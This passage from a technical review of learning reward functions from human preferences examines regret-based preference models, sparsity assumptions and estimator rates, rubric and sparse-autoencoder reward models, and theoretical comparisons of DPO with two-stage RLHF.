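The theorem shows that no pair is much shorter than the absurd pairs, but the true pair could still be slightly shorter. Even a small difference could matter, because under a standard simplicity prior each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so a pair that is ten bits longer is 1,024 times less probable.

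Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true planner-reward pair is considerably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. But the behaviour the planner has to produce is just as complicated. Supporting the conjecture therefore requires evidence that a shorter program produces the same behaviour, not just that the true pair is complicated.

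Even so, relying on a difference of a few bits would be reckless. Which pair is simpler may depend on the programming language, and all these pairs predict the same behaviour, so observing more of it would not reveal a mistake.

A better reply is to assume that people plan well enough to get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. This excludes the reversed pairs, in which people do worse than random, and the zero reward, under which all behaviour is equally good. If we also assume that people care about outcomes and not about their actions as such, we can exclude the reward for doing whatever one does.

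Armstrong and Mindermann accept this kind of answer. They call such premises *normative assumptions*, because observation alone can't supply them, and hope that a few modest ones will be enough when there is plenty of data. They also point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so people must share such assumptions. The theorem therefore shows that simplicity can't replace knowledge of how people make decisions, not that machines can't learn what people want.

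Modest assumptions, such as that people do better than random at getting what they want, leave some important cases unresolved. Suppose someone smokes every day and says they would like to stop. They may value smoking more than their health and plan well, or value their health more and plan badly when there is a cigarette nearby. Both explanations fit the assumption, but the first is simpler because it doesn't have to explain any lapses. Preferring simple explanations will therefore tend to classify people's mistakes as things they want.

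### What people judge when they compare

Learning from comparisons also requires an assumption about how people turn a reward into a choice. When people compare two short stretches of behaviour, called segments, researchers usually assume that the choice depends on the sum of the rewards within each one, or *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people are more likely to judge how good the decisions were. They use regret, which for a segment with no chance events is

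regret = V*(start) − (partial return + V*(end)).

V* is the value function, so regret measures how much the person lost by not acting optimally during the segment.

For example, suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. One segment moves two steps towards the goal and another moves two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts a 50–50 choice. The first segment has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. With these regrets, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98% chance of preferring the first segment.

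Knox and colleagues tested the two models on a delivery game in which a van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and road surfaces, roadblocks and coins brought smaller gains or losses. The researchers taught people these rewards and let them play, then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of segments. They removed people who had misunderstood the game or preferred to hit a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because they had set the rewards themselves, they could compute each segment's partial return and regret exactly.

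Regret predicted the choices better than partial return, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The average prediction error (cross-entropy) was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These errors mean that regret gave the choices people made a typical probability of 57%, compared with 54% for partial return.

When there were few comparisons, rewards learned with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than those learned with the partial return model. With more data, both models reached near-optimal driving. But the researchers had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the partial return model, and without these, it did worse than random driving.

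Part of the trouble is that, under the partial return model, comparisons of equally long segments can't reveal whether a constant has been added to every step's reward. If each step's reward were 1 instead of −1, the predicted choices would stay the same, but the best behaviour would change from reaching the goal as fast as possible to never reaching it. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of every kind always determine the best behaviour under the regret model, but sometimes don't under the partial return model.

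### When the learned reward is really an advantage

If people judge by regret, a reward model fitted under the usual assumption doesn't learn the reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, show that it instead approximates the *optimal advantage function*,

A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s).

The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. The last column of the earlier corridor table lists these advantages, and four of the eight are non-zero. In a game with 30 legal moves and one best move, 29 would have a non-zero advantage. People who want something very sparse can therefore give comparisons that lead to a dense reward model.

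The advantage function also lacks much of the benefit that Ng and Russell claimed for rewards. It can't be much simpler than the policy, because it shows which action is best, and it changes when someone moves a wall in the maze, even though the goal stays the same.

This can make comparisons more informative. The corridor's eight moves form 28 pairs. Only one move earns any reward, so someone who judged single moves by their original reward would be indifferent in 21 of those pairs. Someone who judged by advantage would be indifferent in only six.

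Using an exact advantage function as a reward doesn't change the best policy. But a learned one has errors, and comparisons between equally long segments can't show whether every value is 0.2 too high. In the corridor, that error would make pushing against the wall forever worth 1.27 and walking to the goal only 0.69. An agent that planned ahead with these numbers would never reach the goal. Knox and colleagues instead recommend taking the action with the highest learned advantage, which works here because adding 0.2 to every value doesn't change which is highest.

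Another solution is to keep the regret model and use it to infer the reward, as Knox and colleagues did in the delivery game. This can recover a reward that leads to the right behaviour, but each candidate reward needs its own estimate of the value function, so the learner has to do some planning before it can interpret a comparison.

The difference matters less for most chatbots, because people usually judge one complete response and the reward model doesn't score what comes after it. It matters more for long conversations and for agents that take many steps, where the benefit of a good move may not appear until later.

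### Changing how people judge

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of getting people to judge as the model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. The experiments used similar delivery games with known rewards.

The first was to show people each segment's partial return or regret while they compared segments. The partial return group had 39 people, the regret group had 43, and a control group that saw neither had 42. Both displays clearly shifted people's choices towards the intended model, and the learned rewards led to near-optimal driving more often. This shows that people can be influenced, but the method isn't practical because it requires knowing the reward in advance.

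The second approach was to teach people, ten in each group, to calculate either regret or partial return. Both kinds of training shifted choices as intended. Training in regret also improved the learned rewards, but training in partial return made them worse. The researchers attribute the worse rewards to the ambiguities of partial return, so people can follow a model closely and still provide data that don't determine the right behaviour.

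The researchers trained people on the delivery game and tested them on a different game about a spaceship. Only the partial return training had a clear effect on their choices. The researchers suspect that regret training had no clear effect because calculating regret was tiring. But regret training also had less room to improve the fit, since even the untrained group fitted the regret model better than people trained in partial return fitted the partial return model.

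The third approach changed only the question. Each group of nine people answered one of three questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?". Asking about immediate outcomes produced a small but statistically significant shift towards partial return. Asking about decision-making produced a smaller shift towards regret that could have been due to chance.

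In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They intended this to make people judge a segment by how much it improved the van's prospects, counting good and bad luck. Instead, the only significant shift was towards regret, which leaves luck out.

These groups were small, and the games were much simpler than tasks like judging an essay or a medical plan. Still, people's comparisons changed with the training and the wording, even though everyone in each experiment had learned the same rewards. A reward model fitted to such comparisons could look sparse or dense depending on how someone asked the question, even if what people want stays the same.

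## How much human feedback does assuming sparsity save?

Human comparisons are expensive, and each one supplies at most one bit of information. If engineers can assume a reward depends on only a few of the available features, they should need fewer comparisons to learn it. Yao and colleagues worked out how many fewer they need when feature-sparsity holds exactly.

### The best possible saving

Their *sparse random utility model* combines the reward described earlier, a weighted sum of d features with at most k nonzero weights, with a rule for how people choose:

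P(A preferred to B) = F((r(A) − r(B))/σ),

where σ sets how random their choices are. If F is the sigmoid and σ is 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

The learner estimates the weights from n comparisons. Its error is the average squared difference between the learned reward gap and the true one across those comparisons. If the learned gap is 0.3 and the true gap is 0.5, the squared difference is 0.04. This error covers only the pairs that people compared, not new ones.

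The smallest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to d/n without sparsity, and to k log(d/k)/n when only k of the d features matter. The logarithm appears because the method must find out which k features matter, and the number of ways to choose them grows roughly like exp(k log(d/k)).

The *L0 estimator* achieves this rate. It finds the weights that make people's choices most probable, allowing at most k nonzero weights. In general, this means fitting a separate model for every possible set of k features. With 2,048 features, of which 100 matter, there are about 10^172 sets, which is too many to fit in practice.

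The practical alternative is the *L1 estimator*, which adds an L1 penalty on the weights, with strength β, to the usual fitting objective. Engineers can run it quickly without knowing k. Yao and colleagues proved two rates for it. The slow rate requires only bounded features, bounded weights and a suitably curved F, such as the sigmoid. The fast rate also requires a *restricted eigenvalue condition*, which roughly means that one can use the comparisons to distinguish the important features from the others.

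For example, suppose that in every pair of responses, the difference in word count equals the difference in character count. We could then raise one weight and lower the other by the same amount without changing any prediction, so the condition fails. The slow rate still applies, because predictions for these pairs don't depend on which feature gets the weight. When the condition holds, the theorem also bounds the error in the weights, so the guarantee extends to new comparisons.

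The table gives the rates for 3,200 comparisons, with d = 2,048 and k = 100.

| Method | Rate | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring sparsity | d/n | 0.64 |
| L0 | k log(d/k)/n | 0.09 |
| L1, fast rate | k log d/n | 0.24 |
| L1, slow rate | √(k log d/n) | 0.49 |

If these rates had equal constants, L0 would need about a seventh as many comparisons as a method that ignores sparsity, and L1 at its fast rate would need a little over a third. L1 would lose its advantage once more than 269 features (13% of the total) mattered. Shi and colleagues use rates of this kind to compare two-stage training with DPO.

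### The constants

The constants are large, however. The L0 guarantee multiplies its rate by 24ω²σ²/γ², where ω is the steepest slope of log F over the possible reward gaps and γ is half its smallest curvature there. Suppose choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with σ = 1, and the weights and feature differences each have length at most 1. Then ω is 0.73 and γ is 0.10, so the constant is about 1,300. With a rate of about 0.09, the error bound is roughly 120.

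Under the same bounds, no true reward gap can exceed 1, so a reward model that scores every response zero has an error of at most 1 without any data. The guarantee is therefore useless at this size, and it would take about 390,000 comparisons to bring its error bound down to 1. The fast guarantee for L1 has an even larger constant, about 7,000. The slow one has a smaller constant but still allows an error of about 12 in the worst case.

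Constants in proofs like these are often very loose, so the real errors may be much smaller and still shrink at the predicted rates. Yao and colleagues found support for this in simulations. They generated rewards with 100 features, simulated choices between random pairs, and repeated each experiment 20 times. The L1 estimator beat an unpenalised fit, especially when few weights were nonzero or there were few comparisons. The best penalty also fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts. But these rewards were sparse by construction, so the experiments don't test whether human reward functions are sparse.

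### Tests on language models

Yao and colleagues then trained reward models on rm-static, a set of 76,300 preference comparisons of machine-written answers, and on SHP, a set of preferences over responses written by people.

In the experiment closest to the theory, they froze a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, and trained only a final layer on its 2,048 activations. They set β to 0.5/√n in advance instead of tuning it. The penalised model was at least 3 percentage points more accurate than an unpenalised one and was ahead at every sample size they tried.

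It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from sparsity. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 weights, an unpenalised model can fit every label, including the mistaken ones, so almost any penalty should help. This includes ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights and, like a Gaussian prior, sets none of them to zero. The training settings included a fixed amount of weight decay, which has a similar effect, but Yao and colleagues don't report a comparison with a tuned ridge penalty. They report gains in accuracy but not how many more comparisons the unpenalised model would need to match them.

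When the whole network was trained, the gain was about 0.9 points for both Llama-3.2-1B and the smaller Pythia-70M. The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume fixed features. A network that can change its features could double its activations and halve the final weights, which would halve the penalty without changing any reward.

Their appendix lists gains of 0.8 to 1.3 points for three models on the two collections. Each gain is for the penalty, out of 13, that gave the highest average test accuracy. Picking the best of 13 noisy results would produce an apparent gain even if the penalty did nothing. I trust the figure of 0.9 more because it comes from a curve fitted across all the penalties, and the penalised models did better over a wide range of them.

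### What the share of features means

With the language model frozen and 800 comparisons, the penalised model kept 4.5% of the features on rm-static and 4.2% on SHP. With 3,200 comparisons, it kept 7.5% and 7.2%, so the number of kept features rose from about 90 to about 150. These figures are weak evidence that people's rewards are sparse, although Yao and colleagues describe the kept features as a small and informative subset.

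An L1 penalty produces zero weights whether or not the true reward has any. In the simplest case, it reduces each positive weight by β, or sets it to zero if it was smaller than β. The experiments used a β of about 0.018 for 800 comparisons and 0.009 for 3,200. A feature with a weight of 0.012 would disappear in the smaller experiment and get a weight of 0.003 in the larger one. A reward with hundreds of small weights would therefore produce the same pattern, with a few features appearing at first and more as the data grow.

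The rise is a reason to doubt the lower figure. The penalty shrinks at about the same rate as the random error in the estimated weights, so the share of irrelevant features it fails to remove should stay roughly constant. If only 90 features mattered, and 800 comparisons were enough to find them, more data should have made their weights more accurate without adding 60 others. The 4.5% is therefore better understood as the share of features that 800 comparisons can identify. With 150 relevant features instead of 100, the fast L1 rate is only about 1.8 times better than ignoring sparsity.

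And because the features are hidden activations, even a reliable count of them wouldn't tell us how many things people care about.

### Asking people which features matter

Engineers can also ask people which features matter instead of inferring this from their choices. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general case for more detailed labels, pointing out that if we know which criteria each response met and how much each one counts, we can work out which response wins. We can't work out which criteria a response met just from knowing that it won.

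Peng and colleagues tested this idea with a game about gathering mushrooms, each of which has a texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. A query has three parts:

1. The person chooses the better of two mushrooms.
2. They say which mushroom is better on each feature.
3. They describe in words which features mattered to the choice.

The program assumes that any feature the person didn't mention is irrelevant. It creates extra comparisons by swapping one or more of the irrelevant features between the two mushrooms and keeping the same winner. If the mushrooms differ in all six features and only one matters, there are 31 possible swaps, so one answer becomes 32 comparisons. If three features matter, there are seven swaps, and if all six do, there are none.

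In simulations with one, three or six relevant features, this method needed fewer pairs than ordinary comparisons to learn accurate rewards, and its advantage was largest for the sparsest rewards. It also did better on a flight-booking task with eight features. For that task, real people described 20 randomly generated reward functions, and GPT-4 extracted the relevant features from their descriptions.

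The method can go wrong if someone leaves out a feature they care about. Suppose a person picks a green, pleasant-smelling mushroom over a brown, stinky one and mentions only the colour. The program will add a comparison in which a green, stinky mushroom beats a brown, pleasant-smelling one, and the person might disagree. Peng and colleagues limit such errors by swapping only values that appear in the pair, instead of assuming that smell never matters.

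They also ran a study with 36 people, 12 for each of three kinds of query. Again, the full method learned better rewards than comparisons alone, especially when the rewards were sparse. But the researchers gave participants the reward functions and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score, so the study tested whether people can communicate a sparse reward, not whether their own preferences are sparse.

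Fewer pairs doesn't necessarily mean less work, since each query requires six judgements about features and a description as well as a choice. People who answered the full queries didn't report significantly more frustration than those who only chose between mushrooms, and didn't take significantly longer. A third group, who judged each feature but gave no description, did take longer and found it harder to describe their preferences, which is odd because they had less to do than those who answered the full queries. With 12 people in each group, differences between the participants could easily explain this, so the study provides little evidence about effort.

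### Assuming that some moments matter more

Other methods assume that a few moments in a stretch of behaviour account for most of a person's judgement. Verma and Metcalf (2022) gave an early example in *Symbol Guided Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained one network to predict what happens next and another to predict which of two segments the person would prefer. They used both to estimate which states were important, then penalised reward models that distributed reward differently from those estimates.

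On an eight-by-eight grid, this method learned a suitable reward and reached the goal after 40 comparisons, while an earlier method called PEBBLE needed 96. The claim that such assumptions halve the feedback needed comes from this result. The comparisons came from a simulated teacher that never made mistakes. Neither method worked when segments were only three or five steps long.

The saving didn't come from a state-sparse reward either, because the true reward in each cell was minus the distance to the goal, which is zero only at the goal. PEBBLE struggled mainly because it learned positive rewards everywhere, which encourage an agent to keep wandering. Comparisons between equally long segments can't correct this, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change them. When Verma and Metcalf forced both methods to give rewards between −1 and 0, both found the best policy. This simple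 constraint removed much of their own method's advantage, though that method still recovered the pattern of rewards more accurately.

In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (Verma and Metcalf, 2024), a later version of the method reached at least 80% success on a set of simulated robot manipulation tasks with as little as half the feedback that other methods needed. The result supports the method's assumption about which moments matter in those tasks, but it doesn't measure how much human feedback the method would save, because the preference comparisons again came from hand-written rewards.

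### Reward models with sparse features

Recent reward models use sparse autoencoders to find features inside a language model. *SparseRM* selects the 256 directions along which the model's activations differ most between good and bad answers, then trains a small network to compute a reward from a response's position along those directions. It used about 1,000 labelled examples for each of three tests. The table compares its accuracy with the accuracy obtained from other inputs.

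| Input to the reward | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | 94.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Selected directions | 94.4% | 90.2% | 93.6% |
| Random directions | 93.0% | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| The autoencoder's sparse features | 92.4% | 88.4% | 91.4% |

Selecting directions didn't improve accuracy over using all the activations, so these results show no sign that it reduces the number of labels needed. Random directions did nearly as well, which suggests that information about the preferences is spread widely through the activations. The mostly-zero input did worst on SafeRLHF and worse than the selected directions on every test.

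Policies did score slightly higher, by 0.3 to 1.2 points, when the reward models that filtered their training examples used the selected directions rather than all the activations. *SparseRM* attributes this to the directions changing less between the labelled examples and the policy's own responses.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* describes a reward that is a weighted sum of an autoencoder's features, of which well under 1% are active for any response. The model scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, compared with 71.8 for a conventional model with more parameters. Replacing the trained autoencoder with a random layer of the same size reduced the score to 68.4, so the learned features clearly helped. They made the reward more accurate and easier to interpret, but they did not save feedback. The researchers still trained the model on about 80,000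 comparisons, and the autoencoder had already learned its features from about a billion tokens of ordinary text.

### Rewards written as criteria

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria, such as whether a response includes a necessary safety warning. A language model judges how well each response meets the criteria, and the reward combines these judgments.

*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a shared bank of criteria from about 36,600 comparisons. For each prompt, the method selects six criteria and gives the rest zero weight. On RubricBench, a collection of difficult pairs in which superficial features often mislead judges, a language model was right 59.0% of the time with criteria it wrote itself, 82.8% with the six selected from the bank, and 83.1% with criteria that people had written for each question.

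So a short list can be enough for one question, but only if it contains the right criteria. Sun and colleagues argue that by default models write generic criteria, such as clarity, that both answers meet about equally well. The bank's criteria came from asking what distinguished the better answer from the worse one. On safety, the bank's criteria scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for human-written criteria, perhaps because rare but serious considerations are hard to find in a collection of ordinary comparisons. The full bank has more than six criteria, and learning it took tens of thousands of comparisons.

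In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model propose criteria to explain each of 70 comparisons and revise any that failed to predict the choice. A program then selected a varied set of these criteria and grouped them under five headings. With this rubric, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 80.91% on RewardBench 2, compared with 78.20% for a reward model based on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million comparisons. They describe this as a roughly 370,000-fold reduction in data and conclude that preferences are highly compressible.

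However, the rubric added only 6.54 points, so Qwen3-8B scored about 74.4% without it. The model had already learned most of what the test measures, and the 70 comparisons mainly helped it apply that knowledge. This saves feedback for an engineer who already has a capable judge, but it shows only that the preferences are short to describe *given* the judge. The count of 70 excludes the data used to train the judge.

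Some of these methods don't use human comparisons at all. *C2* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 78.5% for a version of Qwen3-8B trained to use rubrics, starting from only 5,000 comparisons. Those comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by GPT-4. Xie and colleagues also used UltraFeedback for some of their rubrics, but used a dataset with human labels for others.

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward that is a weighted sum of scores on a rubric. The language model being trained scores responses on each criterion and also ranks them. The method then fits the weights to reproduce those rankings. For two of the three models tested, Gemma and Qwen, the resulting reward agreed with conventional reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another, but agreement was lower for the third, GPT-OSS. The method needs no new human comparisons, but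 because the same model supplies the scores and the rankings, a mistaken preference could affect both and the fit would still look good.

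## When does learning the reward first beat learning the policy directly, in theory?

Fitting a reward model can take fewer comparisons if we assume that the reward is sparse. DPO fits the policy to the comparisons directly, so it can use the same assumption only if a sparse reward also makes the policy simple. Under ideal conditions, the two methods reach the same policy, so any advantage of learning the reward first must come from how real training departs from those conditions.

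### How DPO removes the reward model

Both methods start from the same objective. For each prompt x, the policy π should maximise

(average of r(x, y) over responses y from π) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The second term penalizes moving away from the reference policy π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

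The best policy has a simple formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this expression for r into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is never above zero, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

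For example, suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B a probability of 50% each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the best policy chooses A 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, it chooses A more than 99.99% of the time.

DPO uses the rearranged formula, which expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels:

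P(A preferred to B) = σ(β log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x))).

DPO adjusts π to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. In the example with β = 1, the implicit rewards are log(0.731/0.5) = 0.38 for A and log(0.269/0.5) = −0.62 for B. Each is 0.62 below the true reward, so the difference between them is still 1, the same as between the true rewards.

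### When the two methods agree

Swamy and colleagues proved that two-stage training and DPO can be two routes to the same policy. Their result assumes that the available reward models are exactly the implicit rewards of the available policies, and that every optimisation finds the true optimum. The argument has two steps:

1. The reward model and DPO both look for the function that makes the recorded choices most probable. They search the same set of functions, so they find the same one.
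2. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy under that function. By the formula above, this is the policy whose implicit reward is that function, and DPO has already found it.

Their first theorem uses a bonus for randomness instead of the reference policy. The second includes the reference policy, but also assumes that the available policies include the ones that fit the comparisons best out of all possible policies. Both theorems hold for any number of comparisons, however poorly the comparisons cover the possible responses.

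Information theory gives a more general reason to expect no benefit from a reward model. According to the data-processing inequality, no calculation on a dataset can add information about what the data measured. A reward model fitted to comparisons therefore can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and may contain less. The responses the policy generates during the second stage don't add any either, because the reward model scores them, not a person. Swamy and colleagues point out that the best policy could, in principle, be computed from the reward model without sampling any responses.

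But losing information can be harmless or even useful. The average of ten noisy weighings contains less information than the ten readings, but it is usually closer to the true weight than a single reading. A reward model could similarly discard noise in people's choices if it is biased towards simple functions. The inequality limits what an ideal method could extract from the comparisons, and real methods may extract much less.

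The equivalence between learning the reward first and learning the policy directly can fail if the available reward models and policies don't match, or if optimisation is imperfect. Even when both methods have the same set of solutions, they may reach different ones if many functions fit the comparisons equally well, which is common with a large network and a few thousand comparisons.

### When the models can't represent the answer

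Shi and colleagues studied what happens when a set of models is *misspecified*, meaning it doesn't contain the true function, such as the true reward or the best policy. To isolate this problem, they assumed unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. The table shows which method does better on the penalised objective, measured with the true reward.

| | Reward models include the true reward | Reward models are misspecified |
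|---|---|---|
| **Policies include the best one** | Both reach the best policy | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policies are misspecified** | Two-stage training does at least as well | Either can win, but they tie if the two sets match |

One example explains most of the table. Two good responses each have a reward of 12, and one bad response has a reward of 0. The reference policy gives each of the three a probability of one third, and β is 1. The available policies are restricted so that the log-probability of the bad response is the average of the log-probabilities of the two good ones. A policy can therefore make the bad response less likely only by favouring one good response over the other, and there is a limit on how far it can do so.

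Two-stage training learns the true reward and then finds the best available policy. That policy chooses one good response 87% of the time, the other 2% and the bad one 12%, and scores 9.9 on the objective. DPO is instead trained to find the policy that best predicts people's choices. People are equally likely to prefer either good response, and favouring one of them would make the predictions worse overall. DPO therefore keeps choosing each of the three responses a third of the time and scores 8. Collecting new comparisons during training doesn't help, even with a sampling method designed to bring DPO closer to the true objective.

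If the flaw is in the reward models instead, DPO does better. Suppose any policy is available, but every reward model must give the bad response the average of the two good responses' rewards. The best fit gives all three responses the same reward, so two-stage training keeps the reference policy and scores 8, while DPO finds the best policy and scores 11.6.

When both sets have the same flaw, two-stage training and ordinary DPO tie, but *online DPO*, which keeps collecting comparisons between responses from the current policy, can beat them. Suppose the three rewards are now 24, 12 and 0, and the models still place the bad response in the middle. Two-stage training and ordinary DPO choose the best response 59% of the time and score 15.6, while online DPO chooses it 87% of the time and scores 20.3. As the policy comes to favour the best response, more of the new comparisons include it, so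 the model uses its limited flexibility where it matters most. The advantage comes from these new comparisons, which reflect people's true preferences, rather than from skipping the reward model, so two-stage training might also improve if it collected them.

When both sets are misspecified and one contains the other, learning the reward first can produce a better policy than DPO because the reward model is wrong. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the only available reward function rates one of two equally good responses above the other. DPO's implicit reward predicts people's choices better, but two-stage training scores 0.729 to DPO's 0.667. The mistaken reward makes the policy favour one good response, which also takes probability away from the bad one.

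Shi and colleagues conclude from their cases that better reward learning leads to a better policy. This example shows that "better" can't just mean more accurate on the original comparisons. In an appendix, they derive a more useful standard for when the policies can represent every available reward. By that standard, a reward model should get the differences in reward between responses right for the responses the trained policy will produce.

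It isn't obvious which cell of the table describes real language models. OpenAI's InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, so its reward model was much more limited than its policy. Whether that matters depends on how much simpler the true reward is than the best policy, and parameter counts don't measure that.

### When the policy has more to learn

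With limited data, learning the reward first could help even if both sets contain the right answer. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, compared the methods when the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and the policy's scores for responses are weighted sums of d_P features. They measured how far each trained policy falls short of the highest possible true reward. With n comparisons, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the shortfall is about

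√(d_R/n) for two-stage training, and d_P/(βn) for DPO.

The penalty also makes both methods worse, by an amount that grows with β. Setting β to √(d_P/n) makes DPO's term √(d_P/n), so the comparison depends on whether the reward model or the policy has more features. With a million comparisons, 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, the terms are 0.01 for two-stage training and 0.1 for DPO.

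This supports learning the reward first only if the policy needs more features than the reward does. In the main setting that Nika and colleagues studied, a response is a single choice, and the best policy's log-probability is the reference policy's log-probability plus r/β, apart from a constant for each prompt. The policy therefore needs only the reward's 100 features and one more for the reference policy. A policy with 10,000 features is harder to learn because its designer included 9,899 unnecessary ones. Nika and colleagues also extended their results to tasks with several steps, where they expect a larger difference between the number of features the policy needs and the number the reward needs.

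They also considered true rewards that no weighted sum of the features can match. Two-stage training then has an error that more data can't remove. They argue that DPO, in contrast, can reduce its extra error by adjusting β, which agrees with the top right cell of the table. But adjusting β doesn't help when the policies are too limited. In the three-response example, DPO with the flawed policies chooses the bad response a third of the time at every value of β.

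### The value of what comes next

Engineers usually build a language model's reward model from the same network as the policy, so the two have about the same number of features. Shi and colleagues therefore looked for an advantage of learning the reward first that remains when the numbers are equal. They found one that arises because a language model has to choose its first token before its second.

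Suppose a response has two tokens. The first is A or B, and neither earns any reward itself. The second is good, with a reward of 1, or bad, with a reward of 0. After A, the reference policy chooses the good token with probability 0.9, and after B with probability 0.1. To choose the first token well, the policy needs to know its *soft value*:

β log(average of exp(later reward/β) over the reference policy's continuations).

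With β = 1, the soft value is log(0.9e + 0.1) = 0.93 for A and log(0.1e + 0.9) = 0.16 for B. If the reference policy chooses A and B equally often, the best policy chooses A 68% of the time, even though the reward does not depend directly on which one it chooses.

The soft value lies between the average later reward and the highest possible one. With a very large β, the penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, so the soft values are close to the averages of 0.9 and 0.1. With β = 0.1, they are 0.99 and 0.77, because the weaker penalty lets the policy choose the good token after either start.

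The next table splits the best policy's implicit reward, with β = 1, into one part per token. Each part is the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference policy.

| Response | True reward | First token | Second token | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then good | 1 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| A, then bad | 0 | 0.31 | −0.93 | −0.62 |
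| B, then good | 1 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| B, then bad | 0 | −0.46 | −0.16 | −0.62 |

The totals are as simple as the true reward, since they differ from it only by a constant 0.62. The parts are more complicated. A reward model could score each token separately, giving 0 to the first and 1 or 0 to the second, but the policy needs six different numbers. Those numbers also depend on the reference policy, so if it became better at continuing after B, B's parts would change even though people's preferences had not.

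Swamy and colleagues make the same point by describing what DPO learns as a soft *Q-function*, which gives the value of each token, including everything that may follow it. Turning a soft Q-function into a policy takes only an exponential and a division, whereas turning a reward into a policy requires solving a reinforcement learning problem. So the policy can be much harder to learn than the reward, even though every reward can have exactly one matching policy.

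### A sparse reward with a dense policy

Shi and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem about a two-token task. Each token has d features. The reward for the first token is a weighted sum with only k nonzero weights, and the reward for the second is a single feature, which they designed to also contain a weighted sum of all d features of the first token.

For example, with five features, the reward's first-token weights might be (2, 0, 0, 0, 0), while the extra sum has weights of (0.3, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1, −0.5). A reward model can use the second-token feature, so it only has to find the single nonzero weight for the first token. A policy can't use the feature this way because it has to turn its scores for the possible second tokens into probabilities, which cancels anything that raises all those scores equally. The extra sum depends only on the first token, so it cancels. The policy has to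 include it in its choice of the first token instead, which requires dense weights of (2.3, −0.2, 0.4, 0.1, −0.5) even though the reward is sparse.

Shi and colleagues then applied the rates Yao and colleagues had proved. The reward model's error shrinks like (k log d)/n with the L0 estimator and √((k log d)/n) with the L1 estimator, while DPO's error shrinks like d/n, the rate for a method that ignores sparsity. Shi and colleagues also proved that, with enough comparisons, DPO's error can't shrink faster than d/n in the worst case.

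### What the theorem depends on

The reward model has an important advantage in this comparison because the theorem assumes that the second-token weight is known. The reward model therefore doesn't have to learn the extra sum, while DPO has to estimate it from people's choices. Anyone who knows the features, the second-token weight and the reference policy can calculate the sum without any data on people's choices.

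The lower limit on DPO's error therefore can't apply to every way of choosing a policy. Two-stage training chooses a policy from the same set, and that policy's implicit reward has the smaller error. The limit applies to methods that infer the value of later tokens from comparisons instead of calculating it. Two-stage training has an advantage because its second stage calculates what would otherwise have to be learned from human labels. A direct method that did the same calculation could match it, but Swamy and colleagues know of no clear way to restrict the choice to policies that suit simple rewards, except by training in two stages.

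The advantage also requires a training method that favours sparse rewards. Engineers normally fit reward models by maximum likelihood without a sparsity constraint, and the guarantee for that method is d/n, the same as for DPO. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect standard two-stage training to beat DPO unless the training process itself favours sparse functions.

The theorem establishes an advantage over DPO only for the L0 estimator, which is impractical. The L1 estimator is the practical choice, but with 2,048 features (d) and 100 nonzero weights, its rate is better than DPO's only below about 5,500 comparisons (n). The proof that DPO can't do better than d/n requires around d² log d comparisons, or 32 million, and at that point the L1 rate is 0.005, worse than DPO's 0.00006. L1 may do better in practice than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that.

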